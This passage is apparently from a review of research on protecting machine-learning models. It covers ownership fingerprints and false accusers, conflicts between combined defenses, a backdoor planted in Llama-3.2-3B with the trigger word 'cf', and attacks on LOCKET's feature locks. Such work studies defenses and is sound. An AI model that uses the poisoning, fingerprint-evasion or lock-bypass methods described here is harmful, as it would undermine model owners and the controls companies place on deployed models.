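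FIT-Print fixes the fingerprint in advance. The owner registers a particular pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, and adjusts the test pictures until the model's outputs reproduce the pattern. The judge accepts a match only if fewer than about 32% of the bits are wrong, which should happen by accident less than once in a billion times. In the main test, FIT-Print recognized all 48 reused models and made no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent ones. When Shao and colleagues tried to make false fingerprints that transfer, the error rates on independent models hardly changed. However, the one-in-a-billion bound applies to random pictures, and Shao and colleagues have no proof that covers pictures an accuser has optimized. They also assume a trusted registry, which nobody has set up.

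Szyller (2026), now an assistant professor at Aalto University working on the provenance of models, would presumably want more. In his talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, he argued that security has to mean more than having tried and failed to break something.

For language models, *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuser less freedom. A registration authority chooses a secret key and a set of texts, and the owner trains the model to decode scrambled versions of them. Only the judge sends the test queries. iSeal identified the model in every test on 12 language models, under more than ten attacks by a thief who controls the stolen copy. The scheme is close to the remedy in which a judge generates the trigger set, so it has the same bottleneck. It also assumes that the thief obtained the model's parameters. A copy distilled from the model's answers to ordinary questions would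 presumably never learn to decode the scrambled texts.

False claims work on language models too. *SELF* (2025) used optimized inputs to make the fingerprint of an unrelated model, Qwen1.5-7B, closely resemble that of Llama2-7B under a method called HuRef. Malicious suspects can also evade many of the same fingerprinting schemes. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that bypass most existing schemes almost every time. In August 2026, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* still called verifying ownership of language models unsolved, and warned that unrelated models may give identical answers because they share public knowledge.

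In April 2026, Asokan was still saying that current watermarks and fingerprints "overlook malicious accusers". FIT-Print, iSeal and SELF are exceptions, but some 2026 papers still leave such accusers out. *SIF* (2026), a fingerprint for models that handle images and text, considers only a thief and an honest developer. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers only a thief trying to escape detection.

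### Is fingerprinting still promising?

Asokan still called fingerprinting promising in May 2025, two years after the false-claims paper. His group's results support this only in the narrow sense that fingerprints are easier to repair than watermarks, because they don't reduce a model's accuracy and a judge can often generate them after a dispute begins.

Dataset inference, the fingerprint his group studied most closely, benefits least from this. In the false-claims experiments, it performed badly even when everyone was honest. On CIFAR-10, an independent model scored as high as 90.0 and a real copy as low as 72.8, so no threshold can separate copies from independent models. Fingerprinting is still a promising line of research, but a judge should not yet rely on an accuser's fingerprint alone. *SEAL* (2025) goes further and argues that a fingerprint can't distinguish a stolen copy from a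 legitimate deployment. The watermark that *SEAL* proposes instead can't either, because neither kind of evidence shows whether the owner consented.

### A checklist for adversary models

Asokan concluded that researchers should work through the same checklist for every potential adversary, not just in work on ownership. The table applies his questions to the thief in DAWN and to the false accuser.

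| Question | DAWN's thief | The false accuser |
|---|---|---|
| What data do they have? | Natural or synthetic inputs, usually not from the owner's distribution | Data from the suspect's distribution |
| What access to the target model? | Black-box | None when preparing the claim |
| Honest-but-curious (follows the rules but tries to learn more) or malicious? | Malicious | Malicious |
| How many queries? | No fixed limit, but the fewer the better | None |
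| Can they adapt to the answers? | Yes | No, because the claim comes first |

The second adversary looks weaker on almost every line, which may be why researchers overlooked it. Its strength is in the first line, where a defender would have to look.

Asokan also complains about sloppy terms. He objects to "adversarial attacks" because "there are no benign attacks!" He objects to "adaptive adversaries" by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Under this rule, an attacker who knows the defense is the normal case and needs no special name. His own checklist also uses "adaptive", though presumably in the different sense of choosing each query based on earlier answers.

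"Fingerprint" has become just as ambiguous. *iSeal* uses the word for a watermark that the owner trains into the model, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly use it this way. The difference matters in a dispute because a judge can generate a true fingerprint after an accusation, but has to choose a watermark before the owner releases the model.

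## 2022 to 2026: can several defenses be deployed together?

Researchers usually test a defense by itself, but a company can rarely deploy just one. The bird company, for example, may want a watermark, adversarial training and differential privacy in the same model. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, argued that anyone who proposes a defense should test it alongside defenses against other common threats. They rejected the idea that this is merely an "engineering problem" to leave for later.

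The defenses may belong to different parties. In one of their scenarios, a supplier marks its data to trace how others use it, a training service embeds a watermark to enforce its terms, and the company deploying the model wants adversarial training, which conflicts with both defenses. The supplier and the training service would have to warn the company in advance.

### Three conflicts in six pairs

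Szyller and Asokan compare how well each defense works alone and in the pair. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the effectiveness that each defense loses in the pair, and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the accuracy that the model loses beyond what the defenses cost it separately. The defenses are compatible only if

$$\Delta_1 < t_1, \qquad \Delta_2 < t_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{acc}} < t_{\text{acc}}$$

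If any of these fails, the defenses conflict. The limits $t$ depend on the application. In their experiments, Szyller and Asokan allowed drops of up to 10 percentage points each in accuracy and resistance to adversarial examples, and up to 30 in watermark recognition. For ownership methods that produce statistical evidence, they set a minimum strength of evidence instead.

They paired three ownership methods with differential privacy and with adversarial training, and trained over 1,000 small models on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The ownership methods were a planted watermark of 100 trigger pictures, dataset inference, and *radioactive data*, which is a watermark for datasets. The data's owner slightly changes some of the training pictures (a tenth in these experiments), and a model trained on them then makes smaller errors on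 the changed pictures than on the originals. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Ownership method | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted watermark | Conflict: recognition falls from 97% to 12% | Conflict: recognition stays at 97%, but accuracy on adversarial examples falls from 82% to 65% |
| Radioactive data (needs a score of at least 0.01) | Compatible: score falls from 0.202 to 0.19 | Conflict: score falls from 0.202 to 0.003 |
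| Dataset inference | Compatible | Compatible |

Differential privacy destroyed the planted watermark because it kept the model from memorizing the few odd trigger pictures. The remaining 12% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Radioactive data survived because many altered pictures pull the model in the same direction, so no single picture has to influence it much.

Adversarial training replaces every training picture with an adversarial version. This wipes out radioactive data, whose changes resemble adversarial ones. The planted watermark survived, but the model became easier to fool, which a company that checked only its watermark would have missed. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the watermark's randomly labeled pictures make it easier for an attacker to find a small change that produces a wrong answer.

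Dataset inference was the only ownership method that worked with both defenses, but it can wrongly identify a competitor's model as stolen when the competitor trained it on similar data.

All three pairs that include differential privacy meet the accuracy condition on CIFAR-10, but only because private training had already cut accuracy from 92% to 38%. Szyller and Asokan chose a network that could support all the ownership methods, and they acknowledge that other private training methods do better. Still, nobody would deploy a model that misclassifies most images, whether or not its defenses conflict.

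Weakening one defense to help the other didn't resolve the conflicts, but training for each defense separately helped with the conflict between watermarking and differential privacy. When Szyller and Asokan applied private training only to the ordinary pictures and trained on the trigger set without noise, watermark recognition returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on FashionMNIST, but only to 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether such a model is still differentially private, since the guarantee is supposed to cover every update to its parameters. The trigger pictures contain nobody's private data, though, so losing the guarantee may not matter in practice. The same separation didn't resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

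### Looking for a common cause

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of defenses grows. Vasisht Duddu, then a doctoral student at Waterloo, led the group's search for a way to predict the results. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) started with the related question of when a defense against one risk raises or lowers another. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

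They conjecture that two properties of models underlie these side effects. One is *overfitting*, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The other is *memorization*, which they measure for a single record $i$ by training with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P[\text{model trained with } i \text{ labels it correctly}] - P[\text{model trained without } i \text{ labels it correctly}]$$

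A value near 1 means the model gets the record right only because the record was in its training data. Planted watermarks depend on this memorization, which differential privacy suppresses.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence the two properties, including the amount of training data, how many rare cases it contains, the model's capacity, and how far training records lie from the decision boundary. For each defense, they use earlier studies to mark a factor with an upward arrow if it rises as the defense becomes more effective and a downward arrow if it falls. They do the same for each risk. Matching arrows for a shared factor suggest that the defense raises the risk, while opposite arrows suggest that the defense lowers it.

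Take adversarial training and *membership inference*, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. They share six factors:

| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Number of rare cases | ↓ | ↑ | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features of the data | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
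| Distance of records from the boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Difference in behavior between training records and others | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |
| Model capacity | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |

Four factors suggest that adversarial training protects against membership inference and two suggest the reverse, but experiments that Duddu and colleagues cite show that it makes membership inference easier. Counting factors would therefore give the wrong answer, so the user has to judge which one matters most. Here it is probably the difference in behavior, because the attacker measures that directly. Some of the other factors are conditions that help adversarial training, such as having more data, rather than effects of it.

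Even if a defense is correlated with a factor, and the factor with a risk, the defense and the risk need not be correlated with each other. The arrows also come from separate studies of different models. Duddu and colleagues call the common cause a conjecture, and they mark in their survey whether each factor rests on experiments, theory or conjecture alone. They used the framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied and confirmed both by experiment. That is encouraging, but two successes are too few to show how often such predictions fail.

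### Def\Con: four questions about a pair

To find out whether two defenses conflict, a practitioner needs a yes or no. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a flowchart called Def\Con that requires no training runs. It improves on a simpler rule from earlier work, under which two defenses are compatible exactly when they act at different stages. Def\Con asks up to four questions:

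1. Do both defenses act at the same stage, meaning before training (on the data), during training, or after training (on the finished model or its answers)? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Does the second defense change the whole model or all the data? If so, it will probably override the first, and they conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing, they are compatible.
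3. Does the first defense rely on something that is itself a risk? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the second defense reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

Suppose the bird company plants its penguins in the training data as a watermark and later worries that somebody has poisoned the data. A poisoner can install a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. To remove any backdoor, the company trains the model further on pictures it knows to be clean. The two defenses act at different stages, so Def\Con skips to question 3. The further training would also remove the watermark, which is itself a backdoor, so the two defenses conflict.

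The experiment supports this. On FashionMNIST, further training reduced recognition of a planted watermark from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the level of guessing, and changing the watermark's size and frequency didn't prevent the drop. This outcome was hard to avoid because Duddu and colleagues used the same white square for the owner's watermark and the attacker's backdoor.

DAWN avoids the problem because it acts last, adding its watermark to the API's answers. It also worked with differential privacy. On FashionMNIST, copies of a privately trained model still reproduced all the wrong answers that make up DAWN's watermark. However, if a thief trained the copy with differential privacy, the watermark might be lost for the same reason that planted watermarks disappear.

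### How accurate is Def\Con?

Duddu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method classifies correctly.

| Test | Def\Con | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs from earlier studies | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new pairs, standard settings | 81% | 36% |
| 30 new pairs, after tuning the defenses | 86% | 36% |

The new pairs are the fairer test, because Duddu and colleagues had refined Def\Con using the earlier literature. Their abstract reports 86%, up from 81% because one pair stopped conflicting after they changed the settings. The simple rule is a weak baseline, since declaring every pair compatible would score 50%. Duddu and colleagues write that the simple rule got 18 of the 30 new pairs right, but their detailed counts add up to 16.

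One of Def\Con's successes on the eight earlier pairs is doubtful. It correctly predicts that a planted watermark conflicts with adversarial training, but the reason it gives is that the training makes the watermark ineffective. In the 2022 experiments, the watermark survived and the robustness suffered. An owner who relied on this explanation would check the wrong defense.

On the new pairs, Def\Con never predicted a conflict where there was none, but it missed three of the eight conflicts. Missing a conflict is the more dangerous error, because a company might deploy the pair without testing it. One of the missed pairs was adversarial training followed by *pruning*, which deletes the parameters that seem to hold a backdoor. Pruning cut accuracy on adversarial examples from 76.6% to 46.0% for FashionMNIST, and from 37.4% to zero for a collection of faces. Duddu and colleagues suspect that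 the same parameters store both the backdoor and the resistance to adversarial examples.

The flowchart misses this conflict because it checks for overriding only when both defenses act at the same stage. Checking at every stage would have caught it, but would also have rejected pairs that work, such as fairness training followed by pruning.

Def\Con can check a combination of three or more defenses by breaking it into pairs. Duddu and colleagues tried several sets of three. One model with adversarial training, explanations of its answers and DAWN kept 87.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST and 79.4% on adversarial examples, and its watermark was fully recognizable. But they left out ten pairs in which both defenses act during training, including adversarial training with differential privacy, which the bird company wants. Def\Con classifies all ten as conflicting. Other researchers have combined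 these two by rewriting the training procedure, which takes more expertise than most practitioners have.

### From small classifiers to a language model

All these experiments used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Duddu and colleagues argue that Def\Con's questions don't depend on the type of data, but they could apply only four of their eleven defenses to census records. They left language models to future work.

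*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library that gives attacks, defenses and measurements for eight risks a common format, so that researchers can check how a defense affects risks it wasn't designed for. Waheed and colleagues used it on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which they trained to classify texts as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts, and tested whether differentially private training would suppress the backdoor.

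| Poisoned texts | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, private training (strict setting) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | about 100% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 98.6% |

Private training protects less as more records push the model in the same direction. Waheed and colleagues cite a bound showing that an attacker must alter at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\tau$ records to reduce the loss they are trying to minimize by a factor of $\tau$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stricter privacy. At the strict setting, $\varepsilon = 1$, a thousandfold reduction requires at least seven records. The protection that Waheed and colleagues measured against 67 poisoned texts therefore goes well beyond what the bound guarantees.

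Waheed and colleagues present this as a result about attacks, but a planted watermark is also a backdoor. The 2022 study used 100 trigger pictures among 50,000 training pictures on CIFAR-10, or 0.2%, and each had to be memorized separately. An owner who puts one shared pattern into 5% of the training data might keep the watermark despite private training. If so, the best-known conflict in this line of work depends on how many records the owner marks, which Def\Con's yes-or-no questions don't account for. Def\Con's standard watermark is a shared pattern on 10% of the pictures, but Duddu and colleagues took its conflict with differential privacy from the 2022 study instead of testing it again.

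Private training also reduced accuracy much less here. The language model lost 7.6 percentage points at the strict setting and at most 2.0 at a looser one, compared with 54 points for the CIFAR-10 model. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a likely reason is that Llama had already learned most of what it needed from other text. Szyller and Asokan had excluded models pre-trained on public data because many industries can't use such data, but pre-training is normal for anyone who builds on an existing language model.

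The test still covers only a small part of what language models do, because Llama was choosing between two labels, not writing text. The framework from *SoK* may also need changes for models that write. Duddu and colleagues note that generative models overfit little but can memorize training records word for word, so overfitting, one of their two proposed causes, would explain much less.

Using Amulet on smaller models, Waheed and colleagues found that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal. On CIFAR-10, however, agreement between the copy and the original fell from 84% to 79% as they strengthened the training. It then rose to 87%, but by that point the original's accuracy was down to 63%, so a faithful copy would be of little use to a thief. They conclude that interactions vary so much with the dataset, model and settings that direct measurement is essential. Amulet can't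 yet make the measurement the bird company needs, because it doesn't support two defenses that both act during training.

### Locket and what "deployable" means

The chatbot with locked features that Asokan presented in April 2026 shows what else his group expects of a defense in practice. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, imagine a company that sells abilities such as mathematics or writing database queries separately. They require a lock to be:

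- **effective**, so that the model refuses to use features the customer hasn't bought;
- **utility-preserving**, so that the features the customer has bought work as well as before;
- **robust** against customers who try to trick the model or share credentials;
- **scalable** to many features and customers.

Earlier methods trained the model to answer only when a prompt contained a password. Customers can share passwords, and a second lock can undo the first. When He and colleagues used passwords to lock both mathematics and database queries in a model specialized in mathematics, the model still solved 35% of the math problems, close to its original 40%. Question 2 of Def\Con tests for this kind of overriding.

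Locket leaves the main model unchanged. For each feature, He and colleagues train an *adapter*, a small set of additional parameters that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. They use a form of adversarial training, searching for changes to the model's internal activity that would make it answer anyway and teaching it to refuse despite them. When a customer logs in, the system attaches the adapters for every feature the customer hasn't bought. With $N$ features, the company needs $N$ adapters instead of $2^N - 1$ separate models, one for each combination of locks.

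The adapters work separately but conflict when added together. Each one strengthens the model's tendency to refuse, and the sum can make it answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues solved this by limiting the strength of the combined adapter at each layer $\ell$ of the model:

$$\text{limit}_\ell = \tau \cdot \max_i \lVert \Delta W_\ell^i \rVert_2$$

Here $\Delta W_\ell^i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to the layer, and the norm is the most that this change can amplify any input. The factor $\tau$ is at most 1. If the combined change exceeds the limit, the system scales it down, so several locks together are never stronger than the strongest one alone.

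On three models with seven or eight billion parameters, Locket blocked the locked features completely in ordinary use. The best of four attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against password locks. Attaching an adapter takes about a second per session. Asokan and his colleagues also report that Locket works on a model with 70 billion parameters and can handle eight features with losses of no more than 15%.

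The claim that unlocked features lose at most 7% refers to percentage points, so the relative loss can be larger. In the worst case, one model's mathematics score fell from 28% to 21%, a loss of a quarter of the original score, which a customer who had paid for mathematics would notice. This happened when He and colleagues locked general knowledge, because their general-knowledge test also contains math questions.

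The robustness tests also leave out models with several locked features, the most important case for combining locks. He and colleagues attacked models with one locked feature, reasoning that a prompt that defeats one lock will also defeat it when other locks are present. But scaling down the combined adapter may weaken each lock, so a prompt that fails against a single lock could succeed against several. The four requirements also don't cover whether Locket works alongside a watermark or private training, the kind of test that Szyller and Asokan had urged for every new defense in 2022.
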